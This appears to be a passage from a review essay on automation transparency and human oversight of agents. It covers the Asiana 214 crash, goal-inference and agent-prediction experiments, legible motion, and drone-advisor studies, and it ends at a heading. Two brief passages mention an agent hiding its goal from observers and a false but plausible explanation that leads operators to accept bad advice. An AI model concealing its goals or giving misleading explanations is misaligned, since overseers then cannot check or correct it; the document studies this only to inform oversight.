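On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana Flight 214 were making a visual approach to San Francisco in a Boeing 777. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change", apparently to descend faster. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that he didn't announce the change to the other pilots. The system started a climb instead, because the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing.

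The pilot stopped the climb by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. This combination switched the autothrottle to a mode labelled HOLD, in which it left the levers where the pilot had put them and no longer controlled the aircraft's speed.

The pilot could see the HOLD label, the levers at idle and the falling airspeed, but he believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from flying too slowly, as it would have done in most other modes. The label may not have helped, since someone who didn't know the system well could take "HOLD" to mean the autothrottle was holding the speed.

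The airspeed fell from the target of 137 knots to about 103. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that by the time the crew decided to abandon the landing, the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

The NTSB's official report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), lists the crew's mismanagement of the descent and the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control as part of the probable cause. The NTSB also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for describing the complex automation inadequately. Other contributing factors were poor communication between the pilots, too little training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor on board, and fatigue. Even some of Asiana's instructors did not understand the autothrottle well, according to *Asiana 214*, a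 report by the aviation news outlet AIN.

The evidence about what the pilot expected is better for San Francisco than for Nagoya, because he survived and could explain his beliefs to investigators. Both pilots at Nagoya died, so investigators had to rely on recordings. In both cases, the flight data show how the system responded to the pilots' actions, so there is little doubt that people can misread automation in this way. It is much harder to say whether a better display would have prevented either accident, because nobody can repeat the approach to San Francisco, for example, with a clearer label and a well-rested crew.

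### Poor feedback and lost skills

Norman (1990), in *The "problem" of automation*, argues that poor feedback is at fault rather than automation itself. In his view, automation was intelligent enough to take over work from people, but not to handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed as a human colleague would. He proposed making it either less or more intelligent, and wanted designers to assume that errors would happen and to provide continual feedback.

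An autopilot can correct for ice on one wing or a failing engine without alerting the crew. When it reaches the limit of what it can correct, the crew suddenly have to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. A human pilot at the controls would probably have mentioned much earlier that keeping the aircraft level was taking more and more effort.

Norman's argument fits Nagoya well, because the autopilot was moving the stabiliser without making the growing danger obvious. It fits San Francisco less well, because the display showed the airspeed throughout. Woods and Sarter would still call this poor feedback. They distinguish data that is merely available from data that people can easily use, and they want displays that help people notice things they weren't looking for. Such a display would emphasise mode changes and show what the system was about to do. They also warn against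 adding a separate alarm for every problem, because too many alarms distract the crew when they are busiest.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) identified a problem that better feedback would not solve. Designers automate the easier parts of a job and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when something unusual happens. But people lose skills they rarely practise, so the operator may be least prepared when the work is hardest. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that monitoring depends on the same skills, because an unskilled operator wouldn't know what to look for.

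The pilot at San Francisco needed that skill as well as better information. A clear message that the autothrottle was no longer controlling speed could have prompted him to add power. But he would still have had to judge the descent by eye and fly it by hand, and the NTSB found he had too little training in this.

Accident reports can't show how common these failures are, because they leave out flights on which a crew misread the automation and recovered. Woods and Sarter found that such misunderstandings occurred occasionally in normal operations, usually without serious consequences. They persisted even as airlines gained experience. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which advised the FAA, reviewed safety and operational data in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) and found that pilots were still getting confused about modes. Several accidents after the group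 finished collecting data involved similar weaknesses. The group also credited automation with significant safety improvements, which accident reports don't show.

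## Experiments on how well people read an agent from its behaviour

Unlike accident investigators, laboratory researchers can show many people the same behaviour, ask what the agent is trying to do or what it will do next, and compare the answers. They can also choose whether the agent behaves sensibly by human standards.

### Judging the goals of simple figures

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals as Bayes' rule and noisy rationality prescribe. Sixteen participants watched a dot move across a grid that contained a wall and three possible goals, marked A, B and C. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, with a trail showing the path so far, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied the path, the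 position of C and whether the wall had a gap.

When the wall was solid, a dot going around it could have been heading for A or B, and participants rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, participants thought B less likely when the dot took the same path, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. If the dot then turned towards B, they quickly switched to B.

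The researchers compared the average ratings with several models by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that let the dot occasionally change its goal scored 0.97, and one that gave it a single fixed goal scored 0.82. But a crude rule, that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards, scored 0.96, so for most of the paths people could have reached the same answers without inverse planning. The rule failed mainly where the latest move suited A and B equally well but the earlier path favoured one of them. Participants who had seen the dot go around the gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

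In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the dot was pursuing at an earlier point. The model with changing goals scored 0.95 and the model with a fixed goal scored 0.57. People readily accept that an agent has changed goals, so an operator watching a drone replan may not mistakenly average over the whole flight when judging its goal.

The third experiment was the closest to an operator's task of anticipating what an agent will do. Its 23 participants watched between one and four complete trips, then judged which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting point. If the dot had repeatedly gone well out of its way to pass through one square, they expected it to do so again, unless the wall explained the detour. A model that allowed for an intermediate stop scored 0.96, while the model with one fixed goal scored about zero.

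These correlations measure how closely people agree with an ideal observer, not how often they are right. On some paths, the dot went through the gap, as if taking the shortest route to B, and then turned towards A. Before the turn, participants thought B about twice as likely as A. The model agreed, and this was a sensible reading of the evidence, but an operator who acted on it would have prepared for the wrong destination.

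The conditions also favoured the participants. They could see the whole map and every candidate goal, and they knew that the dot was an intelligent agent. The models assumed that the dot preferred a short path and that its moves always worked as intended. Baker and colleagues think people make much the same assumptions, but want further research to test this. The researchers had also designed the paths themselves, mostly as routes that a person might take, so an agent with unfamiliar priorities would be a harder test.

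### Predicting a learned agent's next move

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and it may acquire priorities that nobody chose for it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained such an agent on 30,000 rounds of a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank at the centre of a map and had to attack one of four quadrants each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends were damaged.

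The study had 124 participants, none of them computer science students. They predicted 14 of the agent's decisions, and guessing would have got about a quarter right. After each prediction, everyone saw what the agent did, and one group saw nothing more. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw reward bars, which break down the points the agent expected from each option by source, such as damage to an enemy fort. The last group saw both. Because the explanations came after the move, they could help only with later predictions.

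On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted the agent's choice correctly just from watching it. On some others, every group did worse than chance. In one, the agent passed over a weakened enemy tank that was threatening a friend and attacked an enemy elsewhere. 77% of participants got this wrong, and most of them expected it to attack the tank because the tank had the least health or posed the greatest danger. They seem to have predicted what a sensible player would do, since people who merely lacked information would have spread their guesses across the quadrants and done about as well as chance.

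Accuracy did not improve over the 14 decisions in any group, although participants had up to eight minutes for most of them, far more than an operator supervising several vehicles would have.

The explanations did not reliably help people predict what the agent would do. On three decisions, the group that saw both kinds did worst and the group that saw neither did best. On one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both tried to consider the agent's own health, who was a friend and how much health each enemy had, and chose the wrong quadrant. Seeing both explanations also slowed people by more than the sum of the delays from each kind alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

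On another decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. No participant who saw only reward bars predicted this. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. The useful explanation varied with the decision, and participants could not know in advance which one they would need.

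Explanations did help people describe the agent. At the end of the session, participants wrote down how it made decisions, and those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. Eight people noticed that the agent overestimated its risk of hitting friends, and all eight had seen reward bars. The error was left over from training, when the agent sometimes fired at random. Participants could hardly have discovered it by watching, because the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had another choice.

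A participant could therefore understand the agent better and still fail to predict its next move. One possible reason is that the scoring was too strict, since predicting the agent's second-best option earned no more credit than predicting its worst. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, reanalysed the data, giving partial credit according to how highly the agent rated each predicted option, but still found no significant difference between the groups.

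Koujalgi and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 86 people and an agent that played a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. Some participants saw one or more charts of how the agent had scored each square at its earlier moves, and others saw none. They watched the agent play and then predicted four of its moves. Ten people predicted the first move correctly, three the second, and three the third. Eighty correctly predicted the fourth, when the agent could win immediately.

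The results look better if near misses receive partial credit. On the second prediction, 62% of participants chose the same wrong square, but the agent had ranked that square among its top four. Whether an operator can accept such a near miss depends on its consequences. For example, two routes that the drone rates almost equally may pass the same village or different ones.

Only one comparison between the groups was statistically significant, and in it the group with explanations did worse. On the first prediction, people who saw one particular pair of charts chose squares that the agent ranked about 15 places below its actual move, compared with about 11 places for people without explanations and about 17 for random choices. With several predictions and eight groups to compare, this result may well be a fluke, so the study is better evidence that the charts failed to help than that they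 did harm.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes an experiment in which people predicted Pac-Man's next move from either three screenshots or three saliency maps. Participants could match the maps to the scenes they came from. But the maps show only which objects influenced the agent, not whether it will move towards or away from them.

The participants in the two larger studies had little at stake, since they earned $20 however well they predicted. The board-game agents were also partly random, and one participant complained that it was hard to "get myself to think like agent Sky". If a system behaves consistently, an operator who works with it for months would have more reason and more time to learn its habits. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 106 papers, recommends putting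 consistency ahead of accuracy, because users can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones.

### Making behaviour easier to read

The agents in these games chose their moves without regard to whether people could understand those moves. A designer can have an agent choose actions that people can easily interpret, instead of adding charts or messages.

In 2013, the roboticists Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. The two can conflict because the most efficient path to one goal may at first look like a path to another.

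Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups that stand 20 cm apart, and its hand starts 40 cm in front of the point midway between them. The predictable movement is a straight line, and a quarter of the way along it the hand has moved 10 cm forward and only 2.5 cm to the right. Suppose also that an observer starts at 50/50 and considers a cup about 2.7 times less likely for every 2 cm of movement that would be wasted if that cup were the goal. At this point, the observer would put the probability of the right-hand cup at about 0.69.

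If the hand instead swings 8 cm to the right over the same 10 cm, the probability rises to about 0.92. The whole movement to the cup is then only 1.6 cm longer than the straight line. But a person who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for might wonder why it was moving so oddly.

To plan legible movements, a machine needs a score for them. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, use one that penalises the agent at each step according to how far the observer is from knowing its goal:

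legibility = −distance(β, β*)

Here β is the list of probabilities that the observer gives to the possible goals, and β* is the list for an observer who is certain of the correct goal. When the arm is a quarter of the way along, the score is about −0.44 on the straight path and −0.11 on the curved one. The planner adds up the scores over the whole movement, so it gets a higher total if it makes the goal clear early.

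Their score for predictability concerns the next action:

predictability = (probability that the observer's best guess is right) − 1

It is zero when the observer expects exactly what the agent does, −0.5 when two actions seem equally likely and the agent takes one of them, and −1 when the observer expects something else.

In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) distinguish a third quality, explicability, which is how closely a plan matches what the observer expects, given a known goal. They use predictability more narrowly than Dragan's group, to mean how few ways of finishing the plan the observer still considers possible. On a grid with two equally short routes to the goal, both routes are explicable, but the observer cannot predict which one the robot will take. If a robot instead makes a strange first move that leaves only one way to finish, the rest of its plan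 is predictable, even though the observer would not have expected the plan as a whole.

In another of their examples, a robot's detour looks pointless to an observer who doesn't know that its arm sticks out and might hit a wall on the direct route. Lepers and colleagues score explicability by adding "acting at random" to the observer's list of possible explanations and lowering the agent's score the more probable that explanation seems to the observer. The detour would score poorly with an observer who thinks the robot should take the shortest route.

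### What readable behaviour costs and leaves out

All of these scores depend on a model of the observer. Lepers and colleagues calculate what the observer believes using Baker's account of goal inference, so a path that scores well is legible to people only if they reason in roughly that way. The maze experiments provide evidence that they do for short movements towards visible goals, but much less evidence for an agent carrying out a long task.

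Chakraborti and colleagues explain why tasks are harder than movement. A designer can reasonably assume that people expect shorter paths, but people may have very different ideas about how to carry out a task, such as the order in which a drone should search five villages. Researchers have tried to learn these expectations from the judgements of many people, but Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that the resulting model would fit any particular operator.

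The designer also has to know which goals the observer is considering. Suppose a third cup stands another 20 cm to the right of the other two. The curved reach for the middle cup now lies almost on the straight line to the new one. An observer who thinks all three cups equally likely at the start would give the middle cup a probability of only about 0.30 if the arm follows the curve, compared with 0.49 if it reaches straight for that cup. A curve designed to make the goal clearer when there were two cups would therefore mislead the observer. A drone's operator may be considering a lost radio link or a jammed navigation signal as well as the two sites, and the designer can't list every such possibility in advance.

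An observer can learn only which cup the robot will pick up, even from a perfectly legible reach. The reach doesn't show whether the robot will then fill the cup or throw it away, and the observer can't learn from it about an obstacle that only the robot has detected. The extra distance that legible motion requires also grows with the scale of the task. An extra 1.6 cm hardly matters for a robot arm, but the same proportion of a 200 km flight is 8 km, and a drone low on fuel may not be able to fly that much farther.

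The operator must also be watching at the right moment. Lepers and colleagues allow for observers who see only part of what happens, so that an agent can choose a route where it will be visible. This helps a person standing nearby more than an operator who is watching four other vehicles. In a military setting, a flight path that makes a drone's destination obvious to its operator may make it equally obvious to an enemy. Sreedharan and colleagues show that the same models of an observer can also be used to hide an agent's goal, so a designer may have to choose between revealing the goal and hiding it.

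People may also work better with an agent without understanding it better. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which implicit communication, where an agent conveys information without stating it, improved task results but reduced users' comprehension. A worker who instinctively moves out of a robot's way can do the job faster without knowing what the robot will do next, but an operator who has to decide whether to step in needs to know.

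Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that an agent can balance doing what people expect against explaining why it did something else. A drone could fly the route its operator expects when that adds little distance, and otherwise take the shorter route and send a message explaining why.

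## Experiments on agents that display their intent, reasoning and expected outcomes

Researchers often test agent transparency by giving participants advice from an agent that is sometimes wrong. They vary how much information participants get about how the agent reached its advice, then check whether more information leads to better decisions.

The information could improve decisions by persuading participants to accept good advice they would otherwise have doubted, or by helping them notice bad advice. The difference matters to operators, who might lose a few minutes by refusing a good route but might lose a vehicle by accepting a bad one.

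### Hits, correct rejections, sensitivity and bias

The hit rate is the share of right advice that participants accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they refuse.

Suppose an agent recommends 100 routes to a drone operator, and 80 of them are right. With a basic display, the operator accepts 64 of the right routes (a hit rate of 80%) and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones (a correct rejection rate of 60%). With a more detailed display, the operator accepts 72 of the right routes and still rejects 12 of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise from 76 to 84, but the operator accepts eight wrong routes with either display.

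Sensitivity is how well the operator tells right advice from wrong. The usual measure is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84, 90% into 1.28 and 40% into −0.25. An operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. In the example, d′ rises from about 1.1 to 1.5.

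Bias is the operator's general tendency to agree or disagree, whatever the quality of the advice:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

A negative c means the operator leans towards agreeing. In the example, c moves from −0.29 to −0.51, so the operator agrees more readily. Their sensitivity has also improved, but they catch no more errors than before. A report that a display made people "more accurate" may therefore mean only that they accepted more good advice.

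### Choosing between vehicle plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants sent uncrewed vehicles on missions with help from an agent that recommended plans and was wrong on three of every eight missions. Participants worked with the agent at three levels of transparency. At higher levels, they used its advice more accurately and trusted it more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

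Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, also compared three levels of transparency in a base-defence task and found that operators used the agent more accurately and trusted it more with greater transparency. Both experiments included information about uncertainty, such as a warning that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in ways the agent couldn't predict. Such information can raise the hit rate when the display also includes the agent's reasoning.

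A larger experiment shows more clearly where the improvement comes from. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 200 missions. They compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of being discovered. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores.

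An agent called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A. Participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other vehicle, Plan B. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions because it had either overlooked a relevant condition or miscalculated the effect of one.

Every participant completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. The low-transparency display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each factor. The high-transparency display added graphs of the Recommender's calculated scores, with symbols for the conditions it took into account and numbers for their effects.

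For example, suppose travel time matters most, and an aircraft would take 20 minutes and a ground vehicle 24. Rain on the aircraft's path adds six minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. If the Recommender doesn't account for the rain, it proposes the aircraft. The high-transparency graph then shows a score of 20 for the aircraft, with no rain symbol above it. A participant who compares the graph with the map can find the mistake.

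A mistake doesn't always make the Recommender's advice wrong, however. If the rain added only two minutes, the aircraft would still be faster and the advice would be right. The researchers included such harmless mistakes in 10% of the missions with correct advice, so that participants could not simply reject the advice whenever they noticed a mistake.

The results below are for the 64 participants who received no information about the Recommender's confidence.

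| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice refused | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time taken for correct decisions | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Across 100 missions, participants accepted about 68 of the 75 right recommendations with high transparency, compared with about 64 with low transparency. They refused about 18 of the 25 wrong ones with either display. High transparency also slightly reduced their reported workload and increased their trust.

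The advice itself was less useful than these figures might suggest. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that the same participants chose the right vehicle 84% of the time, and took about 14 seconds, in 20 practice missions without the Recommender before the main task. With its advice, they chose correctly on about 82% of missions at low transparency and about 86% at high transparency. The advice therefore saved time but did not reduce mistakes much, even when the agent showed its reasoning. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the advice, because participants might have done better without it after more practice.

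### Why people agree more with a transparent agent

Other experiments found a similar pattern. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants accepted 94% of correct advice with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency, but the share of wrong advice they rejected did not change significantly overall. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six of the team's experiments and again found that participants accepted more correct advice and had a stronger bias towards agreeing, but did not reliably reject more wrong advice.

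In another task with several uncrewed vehicles, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that participants agreed with advice more readily when transparency was higher. But they also rejected wrong advice less often and were less able to tell right advice from wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft take this as a sign that people do not always process the extra information well enough to check the advice.

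People may also treat an explanation as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could use a calculator to check an agent's advice, but each use cost them money. Those who saw more of the agent's reasoning checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. When the stakes were higher, participants checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice.

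In the 2024 experiment, the high-transparency display may have made this shortcut attractive, because accepting a plausible set of graphs takes much less effort than checking them. To catch the missing rain symbol, a participant had to notice the rain on the map, work out which vehicle it affected and compare the result with the graph, which is a large part of the work of choosing a vehicle without help.

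Agreeing more often is not necessarily a mistake, because most of the advice was right. An ideal participant's bias depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much each kind of error costs:

ideal c = ln[(share of advice that is wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice) / (share that is right × cost of refusing right advice)] / d′

If the two errors are equally serious and a quarter of the advice is wrong, the ideal c is about −0.6 given participants' sensitivity with low transparency, and about −0.5 given their sensitivity with high transparency. Their actual values were −0.23 with low transparency and −0.40 with high. By this standard, participants were too reluctant to agree with the advice at both transparency levels, but high transparency brought them closer to the ideal.

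If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as refusing right advice, however, the ideal bias (c) is zero, and participants agreed too readily with both displays. The same bias could therefore be sensible when an agent chooses between two search patterns but dangerous when it chooses whether to send a convoy down a mined road.

### Labels that show the agent's confidence

An agent could also show the operator when its advice needs closer attention. In the 2024 experiment, the other 67 participants saw a label describing the Recommender as "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned during training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. The researchers expected "somewhat confident" to prompt participants to study the graphs more carefully.

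The confidence labels affected decisions but brought no overall benefit. When the Recommender was highly confident, participants accepted 91% of its right advice and refused 64% of its wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of its right advice and refused 74% of its wrong advice. The labels changed how willing participants were to agree but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Showing the Recommender's reasoning did not change this.

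Confidence labels can be more useful when low confidence is a strong sign of error. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a system's advice about ice forming on an aircraft in flight, along with the system's changing level of confidence. Pilots who saw the confidence level were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. But the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it, and some reported doing so. That strategy would have failed in the 2024 experiment, where "somewhat confident" advice was right more than half the time.

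*Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports no benefit from confidence estimates, in a task involving possible collisions. The abstract of *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) reports that greater transparency improved accuracy, but that adding feedback intended to help people adjust their trust did not improve it further.

### Reasons for changing a convoy's route

An experiment with a different task shows that explanations can help people catch errors. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles on three missions of about half an hour each. An agent called RoboLeader suggested six route changes per mission, two of which were wrong. At the same time, participants looked for threats in camera feeds and answered questions from a commander.

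Icons on the map marked possible hazards on the convoy's route, such as fog or heavy traffic. The commander sent messages about whether a hazard was still there, so participants could learn that their original route was safe even when RoboLeader recommended changing it.

The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20 and counted how many of the six wrong suggestions each person accepted. People who saw only the suggestion accepted an average of 3.25, compared with 1.14 for those who also saw RoboLeader's reason. Eight participants accepted all six, and six of those eight had seen no reasons.

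The reasons may have helped because participants could compare them with the commander's messages. If RoboLeader gave fog as the reason for its suggestion and the commander had just reported that the fog was gone, the suggestion was clearly out of date. Participants could find the error without repeating a calculation, which the 2024 experiment had required.

The last group saw the same reasons and also how long ago RoboLeader had received its information, such as one, four or six hours earlier. They accepted an average of 2.65 wrong suggestions, more than twice as many as the group that saw the reasons alone. Wright and colleagues suggested that the information was ambiguous, which seems more likely than the information overload they had predicted, because the added text was short and the simulation paused while people made each choice. Participants had no obvious way to judge whether a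 four-hour-old report of fog was still correct, and some may have left the decision to the agent.

This is a problem for designers who want to display uncertainty. The age of a report is relevant, and operators might reasonably ask for it, but they also need to know what to do with it. A message that fog in this area usually clears within two hours would be more useful than the report's age alone, though the experiment did not test such a message.

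In a second experiment, participants also saw information about hazards on RoboLeader's alternative route. This time, RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how often participants accepted wrong suggestions. Differences between participants had more effect, and showing the age of the reports again seemed to make them accept advice too easily. The two experiments suggest that an agent's reasons help most when the operator has little other information about the choice.

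### Time pressure, attention and choosing what to see

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or refuse an agent's choice of vehicle. Participants with only 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy but did not remove the disadvantage of having less time.

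People also differ in how well they can use a detailed display. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) compared three levels of transparency in a similar task. Higher transparency helped participants use advice more accurately if they had good attention control, which is the ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore distractions. Participants with less of this ability did not benefit. An average improvement may therefore hide a group of operators whom the extra information does not help.

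One possible solution is to let operators decide when to see more information. Someone who asks to see an agent's reasoning might read it more carefully than someone who sees it on every mission. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments with an agent that was right 80% of the time.

In the first experiment, 73 participants looked at each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before choosing a display. They chose the more detailed one for 39% of missions, although it took no longer to appear. Twelve never chose it. Participants tended to choose it for missions they considered difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost more of their bonus.

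In the second experiment, 88 participants could open the detailed display at any point during a mission. They used it on 43% of missions, and 21 never used it. In both experiments, participants used advice no more accurately when they could choose the level of detail than when the researchers set it.

The experiments cannot show whether the detailed display helped on the missions for which participants chose it, because those missions were probably harder and participants might have made more mistakes on them with any display. The fixed high-transparency display also did not significantly improve sensitivity overall in either experiment, so there was less of a benefit to increase by letting participants choose.

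Practice may explain part of this. In the second experiment, people who used the high-transparency display in the first block of 50 missions did no better than those who started with low transparency, but in the last block, those with high transparency had higher sensitivity. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may need consistent practice to learn to use the additional information. If so, a short experiment may underestimate how much a display would help an experienced operator, or how well operators would judge when to open it.

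### Agents that act without waiting for approval

In all these experiments, participants could stop a plan by refusing it. The Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that travels with a group of soldiers, instead acts without waiting for approval. Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) asked participants to monitor the robot while looking for threats. When the robot's display covered more of the SAT levels, participants understood its situation better and trusted it more, and they did not report a heavier workload.

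Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) varied both the robot's reliability and how much of its reasoning participants could see. Reliability influenced their judgements of the robot more. This is reasonable, since explaining a bad decision does not make it a good one. But participants only watched the robot, so neither experiment could test whether a better display would have helped them stop it at the right time.

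Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) tested more realistic supervision in three experiments with licensed crews in full nuclear control-room simulators. In two of the experiments, the displays made the automation of individual plant components more transparent. This automation included controllers, which keep values such as water levels steady, and interlocks, which prevent unsafe actions. The crews performed better when the automation was more transparent.

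In the other experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures and took control of the plant, and dedicated displays presented it as an agent. The earlier benefits did not clearly extend to this system. A component's display may need to show only the component's current state and what will trigger it. An agent running a procedure may affect many components, so the crew must understand how its actions fit together and what it will do several steps later.

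Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also note that introducing transparency throughout a work system can change operators' roles, how they divide tasks and how they work as a team. A display that improves one operator's understanding could therefore have unexpected effects on the whole crew, for example if colleagues stop discussing information that everyone can now see.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft count this among the studies with experts that generally support transparency, but they advise designers to take care when decisions are urgent. A navigator who needs ten seconds to understand a manoeuvre may be too late to prevent it.

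### Catching errors is different from predicting the agent

Most of these experiments test whether people can catch a bad recommendation, and few test whether people know what the agent will do next. A participant could correctly accept a drone as the best vehicle for a mission without knowing which way it will turn when it meets an obstacle.

Questions about situation awareness do not always test whether participants can predict what an agent will do. In the RoboLeader experiments, participants answered questions about the future by judging how safe the convoy would be, based on threats ahead. They did not have to predict what RoboLeader would suggest next. This matters because people in the strategy-game experiment got better at describing an agent after seeing explanations, but not at predicting its moves.

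The choice between two plans also makes the agent's mistakes unusually easy to correct. If Plan A is wrong, Plan B must be right, so participants who rightly reject the agent's plan always end up with the correct one. These experiments therefore cannot measure how often an operator who rightly rejects a route replaces it with a worse one.

Participants also had the information they needed to check the agent. In the 2024 experiment, the map showed every relevant condition, including those the Recommender had missed. In the RoboLeader experiments, the commander's messages showed which suggestions were wrong. When only the drone has detected an obstacle, the operator can learn more from its explanation but has fewer ways to check it.

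The agents were also often wrong, on between 20% and about 38% of decisions, and participants in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly. An operator in the field may work for weeks without seeing an error, and may never learn whether a refused route would have been better. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants using the high-transparency display rejected a smaller share of the wrong advice when the agent was more reliable. People may therefore check a transparent agent least carefully when errors are rare.

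The researchers also wrote the explanations to match the agent's decisions. When the Recommender overlooked rain, its graph accurately showed that rain had not entered the calculation. In service, an agent's explanation might list rain as a factor when the agent had not considered it. To learn how people would respond, researchers would need to keep the advice the same while varying whether the explanation was true. Since accurate displays make people more willing to agree, a false but plausible explanation could lead them to accept advice they would have refused without it.

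## What reviews and meta-analyses of transparency find

Most experiments on transparency are small, and their results differ, so researchers have tried to combine them in reviews and meta-analyses. Reviews sort the experiments and describe where the results agree. Meta-analyses convert the results to a common scale and average them.

### Results by operator role

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles published between 2000 and the start of 2021. From 1,714 search results, they kept 17 articles that compared degrees of transparency in a safety-critical setting and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Nine of the 17 were military, and the oldest dated from 2014. The reviewers grouped the results by what participants had to do.

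| Operator's role | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals | 6 | Only one study measured it, with mixed results | No change | More accurate decisions in three studies, no effect in one; response times mixed |
| Supervising | 5 | Better in two drone studies and one of three nuclear experiments | Lower in the drone studies and two nuclear experiments; higher in a robot study | Better in the drone studies and two nuclear experiments; worse in the third |
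| Monitoring only | 6 | Better in one study | Lower in one study; longer eye fixations in another | Hardly measured |

Van de Merwe and colleagues call the effect of transparency promising for people who judge an agent's proposals or supervise it, but unclear for people who only monitor it.

The evidence on supervision is thinner than it looks in the table. The same team ran both drone studies, and one of them was preliminary. The three nuclear experiments, which Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed crews, count as a single study. In the third experiment, where an agent ran the whole plant, crews with the transparent displays were worse at detecting when the plant deviated from normal. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the agent's separate displays drew their attention away. An operator with a map on one screen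 and the reasons for an aircraft's actions on another could have the same trouble.

In one study, airline pilots acting as ground operators checked an agent's suggested diversions less often when its display was more transparent. It is unclear whether the display saved them unnecessary work or they accepted the agent's reasons without questioning them.

A tally like this also gives every study equal weight, although the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. If transparency improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment with 20 people in each group would detect this only about one time in four, so several reports of "no effect" could be consistent with a useful display. Van de Merwe and colleagues wanted a more rigorous quantitative comparison, but some of the articles reported too few statistics to allow one. Twelve of the studies also used people with no expertise in the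 job.

### Testing the transparency models

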